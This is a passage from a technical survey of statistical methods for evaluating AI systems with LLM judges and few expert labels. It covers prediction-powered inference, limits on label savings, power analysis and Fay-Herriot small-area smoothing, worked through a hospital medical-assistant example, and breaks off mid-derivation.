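where $\rho$ is the correlation between the experts' grades and the judge's. Each label is then worth $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels without a judge. A correlation of 0.4 makes a label worth about 1.2, and a correlation of 0.9 makes it worth about 5.3. To double the value of a label, the correlation must be about 0.71. In the medical example the correlations are 0.66 in general medicine, 0.58 in cardiology and 0.50 in rare diseases, so the labels are worth about 1.8, 1.5 and 1.3 each.

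Evaluators more often report the rate of agreement, which can be high when the correlation is zero. If physicians pass 90 per cent of answers, and a judge passes 90 per cent at random, the two will agree on 82 per cent of answers. But the judge's grades carry no information about which answers are good, so using them does not reduce the number of labels needed.

The correlation should also be measured within domains. On the PRISM chatbot ratings, where the judge's scores correlated 0.40 with users' ratings, Kawano and colleagues found that the tuned correction reduced the typical error from 2.51 to 2.42 points. That makes each label worth about 1.07 labels without the correction, well short of the 1.2 given by the formula. This is probably because the judge ranked the domains very well, so part of the 0.40 comes from differences between domains, which don't help correct the estimate for a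 single domain. Adding response length and other features of the conversation to the regression lowered the error to 2.15, which makes each label worth about 1.36.

### A limit on the savings

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge no better than the system it grades can save at most half the labels. The paper first shows that, when experts and judge both grade pass or fail, no unbiased estimator built from those grades alone has a lower variance than the tuned corrected estimate. Each label used with the judge is therefore worth at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels used without it. The paper then shows that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the system succeeds.

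Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge grades 90 of the 100 correctly. The judge would be most useful if it rejected all ten wrong answers and ten right ones. Even then, half of the answers it rejects are right, $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and a label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge's ten mistakes were instead the ten wrong answers, it would pass everything and be no use. More generally, if the system's success rate and the judge's accuracy are both $b$, a label is worth at most $2b$, which is less than two for an imperfect system.

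In Dorner and colleagues' tests, the savings were usually below the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, each label combined with an AI judge was as useful as fewer than two labels alone, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the figure came close to two for some systems when GPT-4 was the judge, but never reached it. The models are old, but the proof of the limit does not depend on which models are used.

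The assumption about relative ability is the most questionable. Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, especially if the judge has a reference answer or a detailed rubric. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the system, a label is worth at most $2/\varepsilon$, so a judge that errs half as often could make a label worth four. The medical judge agrees with physicians on 90 per cent of general medicine answers, while the assistant passes only 80 per cent. Yet its labels are worth only 1.8, so a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the system does not guarantee a large reduction in the number of labels needed.

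A judge can also be more informative if it gives a probability instead of a verdict. When Dorner and colleagues used the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer, the judge saved more labels, though for judging the stronger Claude 3.5, each label still did the work of fewer than two labels used without a judge. With these scores, a curve may fit the experts' grades better than a straight line does. Emmenegger and colleagues prove that rescaling or shifting the scores doesn't improve an ideally tuned correction, and that any further gain must come from a nonlinear relationship. They learned the curve from the labels of other tasks, then corrected each task with its own labels. In a simulation where one model's ratings served as the truth, this gave the lowest errors and narrowest intervals of the methods they compared. A curve can't help if the judge only passes or fails answers,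 because a straight line always fits two points.

Several judges together may also predict the experts' grades better than one. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing how often to query each judge under a fixed budget. The method uses mostly cheap judges when the budget is small and adds better, more expensive ones as it grows. In three kinds of language-model evaluation, it had lower error than the existing methods tested, including PPI++ with a single judge. The proof by Dorner and colleagues also covers only unbiased estimators, so it does not apply to methods that accept some bias to use data from other domains.

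### Weak judges and very few labels

An untuned correction can make an estimate worse. Kawano and colleagues estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 task types from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results, using about 27 labels per task type. One auxiliary variable recorded whether an earlier model specialized in mathematics had answered the same question correctly, and another recorded the same for a small general-purpose model. Their correlations with phi-4's results were only 0.31 and 0.33.

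| Estimate | Mathematics specialist | Small generalist | Share of earlier models correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Untuned correction (PPI) | 0.106 | 0.105 | 0.074 |
| Tuned correction (GREG) | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.074 |

The table gives the typical error for a task type. With either weak auxiliary, the untuned correction was worse than using no auxiliary. The fitted slopes were about one third, below the one half needed for the untuned correction to help. With tuning, the correction was no worse than using no auxiliary, but it was almost no better. The last column uses each question's historical difficulty as the auxiliary, which correlated 0.61 with phi-4's results. The fitted slope was close to one, so tuning made no difference.

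Tuning $\lambda$ with few labels can make the intervals too narrow. The fitted slope minimises the errors on the labelled answers, so those errors understate the errors on the rest. In simulations by Emmenegger and colleagues, intervals from 20 to 40 labels per task contained the truth less often than they should, and fixing $\lambda$ at 1 improved the coverage of every method. Once they had recalibrated the judge's scores on other tasks, fixing $\lambda$ barely affected the accuracy of the estimates. They therefore left out the tuning when they analysed their human ratings.

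A slope fitted to ten labels can be very unstable. For rare diseases, the slope is 0.625, but it would have been 0.125 if the physicians had passed one of the two answers that the judge failed.

One compromise is to fit a single slope to the labels from all domains. Kawano and colleagues did this with an average of only 27 labels per task type, and their nominal 95 per cent intervals covered the true value 93 to 95 per cent of the time. A shared slope causes no systematic bias because it multiplies the difference between the judge's average on all answers and its average on the labelled ones, and that difference averages zero over repeated random draws of the labelled answers. Intervals are harder to construct for domains with only a handful of labels.

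### When the judge errs differently by group

Sharing the average error across domains is much riskier than sharing the slope. It is tempting to do so, because 135 labels measure an average error far more precisely than ten do. Mozer derives the bias that results. Let $\mu_g$ be the true mean in group $g$, and $\delta_g$ the average of the experts' grade minus the judge's in that group. The judge's own average in the group is then $\mu_g - \delta_g$. An average error taken over all the labels estimates $\bar\delta$, a weighted average of the groups' errors, so the pooled estimate for group $g$ has the expected value

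$$\mu_g - \delta_g + \bar\delta.$$

The estimate for group $g$ is biased by $\bar\delta - \delta_g$. In the difference between groups 1 and 0, $\bar\delta$ cancels and the bias is $\delta_0 - \delta_1$. This bias does not depend on the number of labels, so collecting more labels of the same kind leaves it unchanged.

In the medical example, the pooled average error is −11/135, or −0.08. Applying it to rare diseases gives an estimate of 0.74, while the domain's own correction gives 0.52. The estimated gap between general medicine and rare diseases is then only 0.04, the same as the gap between the judge's own averages. With separate corrections, the gap is 0.28.

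Mozer's remedy is to correct each domain with its own labels, which is standard practice in surveys. This removes the bias, but for rare diseases it gives a standard error of 0.15, compared with about 0.03 for the pooled correction. If the judge's true error on rare diseases were −0.15, the pooled estimate would be off by only 0.07 on average and would usually be closer to the truth than the estimate corrected with the domain's own labels. Emmenegger and colleagues show that applying the pooled correction first and then correcting what remains with the domain's own labels doesn't combine the two advantages, because the pooled term cancels and leaves the same estimate as using the domain's labels alone.

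The same problem arises when evaluators reuse labels across AI systems. A method from epidemiology, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, makes this tempting. It uses the judge's sensitivity $q_1$ (the share of good answers it passes) and its specificity $q_0$ (the share of bad answers it fails). If the judge passes a share $\hat p$ of all answers, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta^{\text{RG}} = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

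$q_0$ and $q_1$ can vary across domains and systems, so an evaluator cannot measure them once and use them everywhere. In general medicine they are 0.60 and 0.975. Using those values for rare diseases gives 0.73, nearly the same error as pooling. Even with suitable labels, the method is not always the best choice. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which PPI-type corrections have strictly lower variance in large samples.

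Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this kind of reuse on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two AI judges put it 11.5 and 12.7 points behind. Both judges were much better at telling right from wrong in Qwen's answers than in Gemma's. When the two systems share one set of labels, the formula divides the gap in the judge's pass rates by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$. For the judge that put Gemma 12.7 points behind, this divisor was only 0.38 on Qwen's answers, so the correction widened the deficit to 33.0 points. The 95 per cent interval ran from 19.4 to 49.3 points behind, which excluded Gemma's true lead.

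With separate labels for each system, PPI++ put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 14 points, and three of its four intervals lay entirely above the true difference. All four intervals came from one split of the same questions, so the three misses are not independent. Fiedler recommends measuring $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ for each system before trusting any comparison. A large difference in this quantity between systems is a clear warning, but a comparison can still be wrong when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the differences were within sampling error, yet the shared correction still produced a clear gap between two systems that were practically tied.

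### How many labels to collect

The variance formula also lets an evaluator plan a study. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the number of labels needed to detect a difference $\Delta$ from a reference value. For a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detection, let $S = \Delta/(1.96+0.84)$. Labels alone require $n = \sigma_y^2/S^2$. With a judge and a very large pool of unlabelled answers, this falls to roughly $(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_y^2/S^2$. For a pool of $N$ answers, the full formula is

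$$n \ge \frac{\sigma_y^2 - S^2N + \sqrt{(\sigma_y^2 - S^2N)^2 + 4S^2N\sigma_y^2(1-\rho^2)}}{2S^2}.$$

Suppose the hospital requires a pass rate of 0.80 and wants to detect a shortfall if the true rate in cardiology is 0.72. Then $\Delta$ is 0.08 and $S$ is about 0.0286. The variance of the grades is 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20. The judge passed 17 of the 18 answers that physicians passed and failed 4 of the 7 that physicians failed, which gives $\rho^2 \approx 0.34$. Without the judge, the hospital would need to label 248 answers. With the judge, the rule of thumb gives about 165, and the full formula with 1,500 answers gives 173. If the hospital cares only about these 1,500 answers, not future ones, about 150 labels are enough. With its present 25 labels, it has roughly a one in five chance of detecting the shortfall.

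*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* approaches the problem from the other direction. The evaluator first works out $n^*$, the number of labels she would need without a judge, and then finds how many she needs with one:

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{N/n^* - 1}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

If $n^*$ is 200, $\rho^2$ is 0.70 and the judge grades 2,000 answers, 65 labels are enough. Having the judge grade more answers soon stops helping, because the number of labels needed cannot fall below $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, which is 60 here. For cardiology, this formula gives about 174 labels, almost the same as the other formula.

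Both calculations depend on a correlation that the evaluator must estimate from a pilot study. With 25 pilot labels, a rough 95 per cent interval for the cardiology correlation runs from 0.24 to 0.79. For that range, the rule of thumb implies that the hospital might need from about 90 to 230 labels. Planning with a correlation near the low end is safer, because overestimating it makes the study too small.

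When two assistants are compared on the same questions, the relevant correlation is between the difference in the experts' grades for the two answers and the difference in the judge's grades. The power analysis by Chen and colleagues shows that this correlation can be much higher or lower than the correlation between the judge's and the experts' grades for either assistant alone. A judge that grades each assistant fairly well may still be poor at telling which gave the better answer.

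Labels are also more useful in domains where the judge is less reliable. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* considers two groups of 500 answers, with $\rho^2$ of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match 200 labels without a judge, the design with the fewest labels takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. But this saves only a modest share of the labels needed when sampling both groups at the same rate. The saving was 12.9 per cent when $\rho^2$ was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, and just over 2 per cent when the values were 0.6 and 0.3.

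Those designs aim for a precise overall average, whereas the hospital needs a figure for each domain. Cardiology would need about 150 labels to match the standard error of 0.03 in general medicine. Rare diseases would also need about 150, even after adjusting for the large share of its 500 answers that would be labeled. At 150 labels each, thirty specialties would need 4,500 labels, or about 375 hours of physicians' time.

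## Borrowing strength from other domains

Few evaluators can pay for 375 hours of physicians' time. The alternative is to use labels from other domains in each domain's estimate, which survey statisticians call borrowing strength. Applying one average judge error to every domain is a crude way to do this and leaves a bias that more labels don't remove. A more careful way is to use the model that Fay and Herriot built to estimate incomes in small places, which averages a domain's own estimate with a prediction based on the other domains.

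### The Fay-Herriot model

The model has two parts. The sampling model describes how far a direct estimate $\hat\theta_i$ may lie from the true domain mean $\theta_i$:

$$\hat\theta_i = \theta_i + e_i, \qquad e_i \sim N(0, d_i),$$

where $d_i$ is the sampling variance. The linking model describes what the domain means have in common:

$$\theta_i = x_i^\top\beta + v_i, \qquad v_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

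Here $x_i$ holds facts about the domain as a whole, such as the judge's average grade, and every domain shares the coefficients $\beta$. The prediction $x_i^\top\beta$ is the synthetic estimate. The between-domain variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much the true means differ from the predictions.

Suppose the smoothed estimate puts a weight $w$ on the direct estimate and $1-w$ on the synthetic one. Its error is then $w e_i - (1-w)v_i$. The two parts are independent, so the mean squared error is $w^2 d_i + (1-w)^2\sigma^2$. This is smallest at

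$$\gamma_i = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d_i}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \hat\theta_i^{\text{S}} = \gamma_i\hat\theta_i + (1-\gamma_i)\,x_i^\top\beta.$$

If the model is right and its parameters are known, the mean squared error at that weight is $\gamma_i d_i$, which is below the sampling variance $d_i$.

Suppose the hospital has fitted such a regression across many specialties, with the judge's average as the covariate. It predicts pass rates of 0.79, 0.77 and 0.74 for the three domains. The between-domain variance is 0.0036, so true pass rates typically differ from the predictions by 0.06.

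| Domain | Corrected estimate | Sampling variance | Synthetic estimate | Weight on corrected estimate | Smoothed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine | 0.80 | 0.0010 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.798 |
| Cardiology | 0.76 | 0.0064 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.766 |
| Rare diseases | 0.52 | 0.0233 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.711 |

The estimates for general medicine and cardiology barely change, because their corrected and synthetic estimates almost agree. The estimate for rare diseases rises from 0.52 to 0.71. The corrected estimate for that domain has a typical error of 0.15, so it gets little weight compared with the synthetic estimate, which has a typical error of 0.06.

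In practice, the between-domain variance $\sigma^2$ has to be estimated from the data. The squared gap between a direct and a synthetic estimate is $\sigma^2 + d_i$ on average, so a simple method subtracts $d_i$ from each squared gap, averages the results over the domains, and replaces a negative answer with zero. The three domains here would give 0.006, nearly all of it from rare diseases. Without rare diseases, the variance estimate and every weight would be zero, and the smoothed estimates would equal the regression's predictions. Three domains are too few for this calculation. A zero can occur with more domains too, but adjusted maximum likelihood, a method Rao and Rao point to, always gives a positive value.

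The model also treats $d_i$ as known, although the evaluator has to estimate it from the same few labels. If the judge had agreed with the physicians on all ten rare-disease answers, the estimated sampling variance would be zero and the corrected estimate would get all the weight. To avoid this, statisticians usually smooth the variance estimates across areas first. For example, assuming the judge's errors vary equally in all three domains lowers the sampling variance for rare diseases to 0.012. The corrected estimate's weight then rises to 0.23, and the smoothed estimate becomes 0.69.

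### Where the prediction comes from

The methods proposed for AI evaluation differ mainly in how they obtain the synthetic estimate. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) estimated the accuracy of four small language models on individual topics within question-answering tests. They used no judge, so the direct estimate was the share of sampled questions that a model answered correctly. For the synthetic estimate, they used a regression to predict that share from the topic's description, the model's confidence scores, and the identity of the model and task. They combined the two estimates with the Fay-Herriot weight, estimating the between-domain variance from the topics themselves, an approach called empirical Bayes.

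Over 1,000 repeated samples, the mean squared error of the combined estimates was on average 30 per cent below that of the direct estimates and 20 per cent below that of the regression. The direct estimate was generally more accurate than the regression for topics with more than 15 questions, while the regression tended to do better for smaller topics. The combined estimate stayed close to whichever was better. But removing the topic descriptions from the regression made little difference, so the regression seems to have predicted mainly how good each model was overall. Smoothing also made the estimates slightly worse where the direct estimates were already precise. On text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, it raised the mean squared error from 0.0010 to 0.0016.

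In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) studied groups of people instead of topics. They evaluated a model that predicted which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They divided 5,000 patients by race, age and gender into 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 patients. Only six patients were Hispanic women over 80.

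The lasso regression has a term for each race, age band and gender, and another for each of the 32 groups. It penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. With no penalty it reproduces the direct estimates, and with a very heavy one it gives every group the overall average. Cross-validation, which tests each setting on data left out of the fit, picks a penalty in between. The estimate for the six Hispanic women over 80 thus draws on other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. For groups of 25 or fewer, the lasso's errors were far smaller than those of the direct estimates. Empirical Bayes did about as well overall, though the lasso tended to be best in small groups and empirical Bayes was marginally better in large ones.

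Neither method uses an AI judge. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, use the judge, or any other predictor, in two ways. They compute the tuned corrected estimate in each domain, then shrink it towards the predictor's own average for that domain:

$$\hat\theta_i = \omega_i\,\hat\theta_i^{\text{tuned}} + (1-\omega_i)\,\bar f_i, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\omega}{\omega + d_i}.$$

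The single number $\omega$ replaces the between-domain variance. Li and Ignatiadis choose it by minimising an unbiased estimate of the total squared error over all domains. That estimate must account for the correlation between $\hat\theta_i^{\text{tuned}}$ and $\bar f_i$, since both depend on the predictor's average. They prove that with enough domains the average error is no larger than that of either the tuned corrected estimate or the predictor's average.

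Their tests on Amazon reviews used a weak and a strong version of the same predictor. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000.

| Estimate | Off-the-shelf predictor | Fine-tuned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Predictor's average | 41.3 | 3.9 |
| Tuned corrected estimate | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| Adaptive shrinkage | 8.5 | 3.3 |

The fine-tuned predictor's averages were so accurate that correcting them with a few labels made them worse. Adaptive shrinkage improved on both sources in each case, without needing to know in advance which predictor was good.

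Leaving out the regression is a disadvantage, however, when the judge has a consistent bias. Suppose a judge is ten points too lenient in every domain. All its averages are wrong, so $\omega$ would be large and the estimates would hardly move towards them. A Fay-Herriot regression would correct for the ten points through its intercept and predict every domain perfectly.

### Prediction-powered smoothing

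Kawano and colleagues keep the regression in their method, prediction-powered smoothing, which uses the tuned corrected estimate as the direct estimate in a Fay-Herriot model. A judge's grades of single outputs reduce the sampling variance, and its domain averages can also improve the prediction. They fit the model by Bayesian methods, which average over plausible values of the between-domain variance instead of relying on one.

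A second version uses a taxonomy, a nested classification of the domains. It replaces the single domain effect $v_i$ with one effect for each level:

$$\theta_i = x_i^\top\beta + \sum_{r=1}^{R} v^{(r)}_{a_r(i)},$$

where $a_r(i)$ is the category that contains domain $i$ at level $r$. Cardiology, for example, might have one effect that it shares with the rest of internal medicine and another of its own. Each level has its own variance, which the model estimates from the data. If the categories at some level don't differ, that variance comes out near zero and the level has almost no influence.

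Kawano and colleagues compared these methods with five others on the Open LLM Leaderboard data, where the untuned correction had done badly with weak auxiliaries. The data cover 9,324 questions from five test sets, and each of 100 replications drew a tenth of them at random. The three auxiliaries were the same as before, and each question's historical difficulty was based on about 2,200 earlier models. Each smoothed estimate also used the auxiliary's average for the task type as its covariate. The table gives the typical error in estimating phi-4's accuracy on the 34 task types, with about 27 labels per type.

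| Estimate | Mathematics specialist | Small generalist | Share of earlier models correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Untuned correction (PPI) | 0.106 | 0.105 | 0.074 |
| Tuned correction (GREG) | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.074 |
| Labels alone, smoothed | 0.078 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| Tuned correction, smoothed | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.061 |
| Labels alone, smoothed with taxonomy | 0.074 | 0.071 | 0.065 |
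| Tuned correction, smoothed with taxonomy | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.059 |

Smoothing with the taxonomy and the tuned correction gave the lowest error with every auxiliary. With the best auxiliary, the error was 0.059. Using labels alone took twice as many labels to reach a similar error of 0.056. The best smoothed estimate had 27 per cent less error than labels alone when a tenth of the questions had labels, but the advantage fell to 18 per cent when three tenths did.

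Kawano and colleagues also added the components one at a time:

| Components | Mathematics specialist | Small generalist | Share of earlier models correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.0819 | 0.0819 | 0.0819 |
| Add shrinkage towards a common average | 0.0804 | 0.0804 | 0.0804 |
| Add the tuned correction | 0.0782 | 0.0797 | 0.0722 |
| Add the auxiliary's domain average as covariate | 0.0753 | 0.0714 | 0.0606 |
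| Add the taxonomy | 0.0720 | 0.0702 | 0.0594 |

Pooling the domains without any other information lowered the error by only 2 per cent. The task types range from following instructions to competition mathematics, so an average over all of them is a poor guess for any one. The between-domain variance is therefore large, and the direct estimates keep most of the weight. The covariate produced the largest gain both with the generalist and with the record of earlier models.

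Results from other AI systems are useful covariates because systems tend to find the same subjects easy or hard. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which borrows strength through a model of individual questions, also found that systems good at one subject are usually good at others. Across 4,272 language models, the median correlation between scores in two subjects was 0.916. But no earlier system has answered the questions a hospital's assistant received last month, so the covariates there have to come from a judge and from the conversations themselves.

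The PRISM chatbot ratings are a closer parallel. With about 108 labels per domain, smoothing reduced the typical error of the tuned correction from 2.42 points to 2.25, and adding the taxonomy reduced it to 1.94. Without the taxonomy, but with response length and other features of the conversation, the smoothed estimate had an error of 1.53, lower than the 1.68 from labels alone with twice as many of them. Adding the taxonomy to that estimate made the model more elaborate but less accurate, raising the error to 1.72.

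### Why equally accurate judges differ in value

The mathematics specialist and the small generalist were almost equally good at predicting phi-4's result on a single question. However, adding the specialist's domain averages as a covariate lowered the error by 4 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the generalist's. The specialist did well on mathematics tasks and poorly on instruction-following, so its averages were a misleading guide to the domains in which phi-4 would succeed.

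Kawano and colleagues expect the same of AI judges. For example, two judges might each grade 80 per cent of the answers correctly across ten domains of 100 answers each. One wrongly passes ten answers and wrongly fails ten in every domain, so its mistakes cancel and its domain averages are exactly right. The other makes no mistakes in five domains but wrongly passes 40 answers in each of the other five. Its averages for those five are 40 points too high, and a regression on its domain averages will predict badly.

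If the five bad domains belong to the same branch of a taxonomy, a category effect can absorb much of the second judge's error. This happened with the specialist, which gained more from the taxonomy than the other auxiliaries did. An evaluator choosing between judges should therefore check how closely each judge's domain averages match the experts', as well as how well it agrees with them on single answers.

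### Sharing the judge's curve

Emmenegger and colleagues use the other domains, which they call tasks, only to fit a rising curve that converts a judge's score into the expected human rating. They do not move a task's estimate towards a prediction. If the curve is wrong for a task, correcting the estimate with that task's own labels removes the resulting bias, and the only harm is a noisier estimate. A more cautious version blends this curve with one fitted to the task's own labels.

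Only a curve that bends can improve on the tuned correction, because rescaling or shifting the scores leaves $\rho$, their correlation with the human ratings, unchanged. If $R^2$ is the share of the variation in human ratings that the best curve explains, the largest possible reduction in variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)S_y^2\,(R^2-\rho^2),$$

where $S_y^2$ is the variance of the human ratings. For example, if a straight line explains 34 per cent of the variation and the best curve explains 44 per cent, a label's worth rises from 1.5 to 1.8 labels used without a judge. If the best curve is itself a straight line, there is nothing to gain.

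The study's 72 tasks use answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro to questions about the 2024 US election. Each question had two sets of versions. In the first, the user named one of six racial identities or none, which gives 21 pairs of versions to compare for each model. In the second, the user named one of two political identities or none, which gives three pairs for each model. GPT-5 mini was the judge.

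On the human ratings, which cover 40 of the 186 pairs of answers in each task, the shared curve gave narrower intervals than the other methods, especially when labels were fewest. The cautious version caught up as labels increased. Since nobody rated the remaining pairs, the evidence that the estimates were also more accurate comes only from the simulation, which treated GPT-5 mini's scores as the truth and used GPT-4o mini as the judge. The intervals from the human ratings also probably overstate the benefit of bending the curve. No method in that comparison was tuned, so part of the improvement may come from rescaling the scores, which tuning would also have done.

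Sharing a curve is safer than smoothing for any single domain, but the variance still falls only in proportion to the number of labels from that domain. With ten labels, it remains large unless the judge is very good. Smoothing can reduce the variance much further because it accepts some bias. Emmenegger and colleagues point out that an evaluator can do both by smoothing the estimates that the shared curve produces.

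### When smoothing hides a bad domain

The main objection to smoothing is that it may conceal the domain an evaluator most needs to find. If physicians would really pass only half of the rare-disease answers, a smoothed figure of 0.71 hides a serious failure. Bhadra and Polson (2026), in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation*, trace the problem to the weight, which depends on the variances and not on how unusual a domain looks. Two domains with the same sampling variance get the same weight, even if one is truly exceptional and the other had an unlucky draw. For rare diseases, the smoothed estimate keeps, on average, only 13 per cent of any true gap between the domain and its prediction.

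The mathematical case for smoothing concerns the total error over all domains, so it does not answer this objection. In 1961 James and Stein described a way to shrink several estimates at once that lowers their total squared error whatever the true means are, provided the errors are normal and of known, equal size. Individual estimates can still get worse. In Li and Ignatiadis's test with the fine-tuned predictor, adaptive shrinkage cut the average squared error by 86 per cent compared with labels alone, but it made the estimates less accurate in about a fifth of the domains.

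On the other hand, the estimate of 0.52 is weak evidence of a failure. Under the model, the gap between a direct estimate with this sampling variance and its prediction has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.0036+0.0233}$, or 0.16, so about 9 per cent of such domains would have a direct estimate at least 0.22 below the prediction. Among thirty specialties with ten labels each, two or three would look this bad even if none was unusual. A hospital that withdrew the assistant from all of them would often be reacting to chance.

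A better covariate can help by changing the prediction. One candidate is the share of answers that users flagged, which is known for every domain. Flagged answers can't replace a random sample, but their share may help predict the pass rate. If a regression that included this share predicted 0.60 for rare diseases, the smoothed estimate would be 0.59 at the same weight. However, a covariate that improves predictions in general also lowers the between-domain variance, and therefore the weight on every direct estimate. This makes it even harder to detect a domain whose pass rate still differs from its prediction.

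The standard way to fit the regression gives the most influence to domains with precise direct estimates, although their smoothed estimates depend least on the regression's prediction. Rao and Rao describe an alternative, observed best prediction, which gives more influence to domains with large sampling variances. It can be considerably more accurate when the regression has the wrong form, and with many domains it compares well with the standard fit even when the form is right.

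A taxonomy helps when the assistant does badly across related domains, but not when it does badly in only one of them. If the assistant also did badly on genetic and metabolic disorders, a category effect would lower the prediction for rare diseases. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) restricts borrowing to related domains. In its model, results on Python code are used to estimate performance on C++ code, but results on legal questions are not.

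Heavy-tailed priors address that case. The Fay-Herriot model assumes that the domain effects $v_i$ follow a normal distribution, which makes very large effects practically impossible, so the model attributes much of any large gap to sampling error. A heavy-tailed distribution allows a few domains to be far from their predictions. *A two-component normal mixture alternative to the Fay-Herriot model* (2015) credits this idea to Angers and Berger (1991) and Datta and Lahiri (1995). The latter showed that the estimates for extreme outliers then converge to their direct estimates. The 2015 paper's model draws the effects for a small share of areas from a normal distribution with a larger variance.

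Bhadra and Polson study the horseshoe prior, which gives each domain its own scale $\lambda_i$:

$$v_i \sim N(0, \tau^2\lambda_i^2), \qquad \lambda_i \sim C^+(0,1).$$

The common scale $\tau$ pulls all domains towards their predictions, while the half-Cauchy distribution $C^+$ occasionally produces a very large $\lambda_i$ that frees a domain from the pull. They prove that when the gap is large, the estimate is approximately

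$$\hat\theta_i - \frac{2d_i}{\hat\theta_i - x_i^\top\beta}.$$

The horseshoe's adjustment gets smaller as the gap grows, whereas the Fay-Herriot model always removes the same fraction of the gap. At a gap of five standard errors, the horseshoe removes only about 8 per cent.

With ten labels, the heavy-tailed prior does not help with rare diseases. The gap of 0.22 is only about one and a half standard errors, too small for the formula to apply. A gap of five standard errors would be 0.76, which is more than the predicted pass rate, so no estimate could fall that far below it. But if 100 labels gave the same estimate of 0.52, the gap would be about five standard errors. The horseshoe estimate would then be roughly 0.54, while the Fay-Herriot estimate would still be about 0.60. The heavy-tailed prior therefore keeps a bad domain's estimate from being pulled far toward its prediction only when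 there are enough labels to show that the domain is bad.

The horseshoe also has drawbacks. Scottish lip cancer rates vary smoothly from one district to the next, and a model that smooths each district towards its neighbours predicted held-out districts better than the horseshoe did. The horseshoe was more useful for flagging districts with exceptional rates. Bhadra and Polson's theorem also implies that the horseshoe does not protect a domain whose own figure is wrong, although they present it as a protection against misreported figures. If physicians graded one specialty with the wrong instructions and its pass rate came out absurdly low, the horseshoe estimate would stay close to that wrong figure.

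The simplest safeguard is to report the direct estimate, its standard error and its weight alongside the smoothed estimate. Readers would then see that the rare-disease figure of 0.71 combines a corrected estimate of 0.52, which has a standard error of 0.15, with a prediction that has 87 per cent of the weight. They would also be less likely to take the similar smoothed figures for the three domains as proof that the assistant performs about equally well in each. Herlihy and colleagues were similarly cautious about their diabetes data. They found no detectable difference between groups in how often the system missed patients who later returned to hospital, but attributed this to small samples rather than equal performance.

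A wide gap between the direct and smoothed estimates also shows where to collect more labels. Physicians would need seven and a half hours to label ninety more rare-disease answers. If the direct estimate stayed near 0.52 with those labels added, the failure would be visible with or without smoothing.

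## Estimating how wrong each domain's figure may be

Until physicians grade those ninety answers, the hospital has a smoothed estimate of 0.71 for rare diseases and needs to know how far off it may be. For a direct estimate from random labels, the standard error is enough. A smoothed estimate also has bias, so its variance alone can be badly misleading. If the regression's prediction stays fixed, redrawing each domain's labels would typically move the estimate by only 0.020 in rare diseases, compared with 0.029 in cardiology and 0.025 in general medicine. Rare diseases would then appear to have the most precise estimate despite having the fewest labels. Its estimate moves so little because 87 per cent of the weight is on the prediction, which hardly depends on the domain's ten labels. The mean squared error (MSE) includes both the variance and the possible error in that prediction.

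### The Prasad-Rao estimator

In 1990, Prasad and Rao published what became the standard estimator of this MSE. It starts from the error that would remain if the hospital knew the regression coefficients $\beta$ and the between-domain variance $\sigma^2$ exactly:

$$g_{1i} = \gamma_i d_i = \frac{\sigma^2 d_i}{\sigma^2+d_i}.$$

The square root of this term gives a typical error of 0.028 in general medicine, 0.048 in cardiology and 0.056 in rare diseases.

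The hospital has to estimate the coefficients, which makes the prediction itself uncertain. The prediction has weight $1-\gamma_i$ in the smoothed estimate, so this adds

$$g_{2i} = (1-\gamma_i)^2\,\text{Var}(x_i^\top\hat\beta).$$

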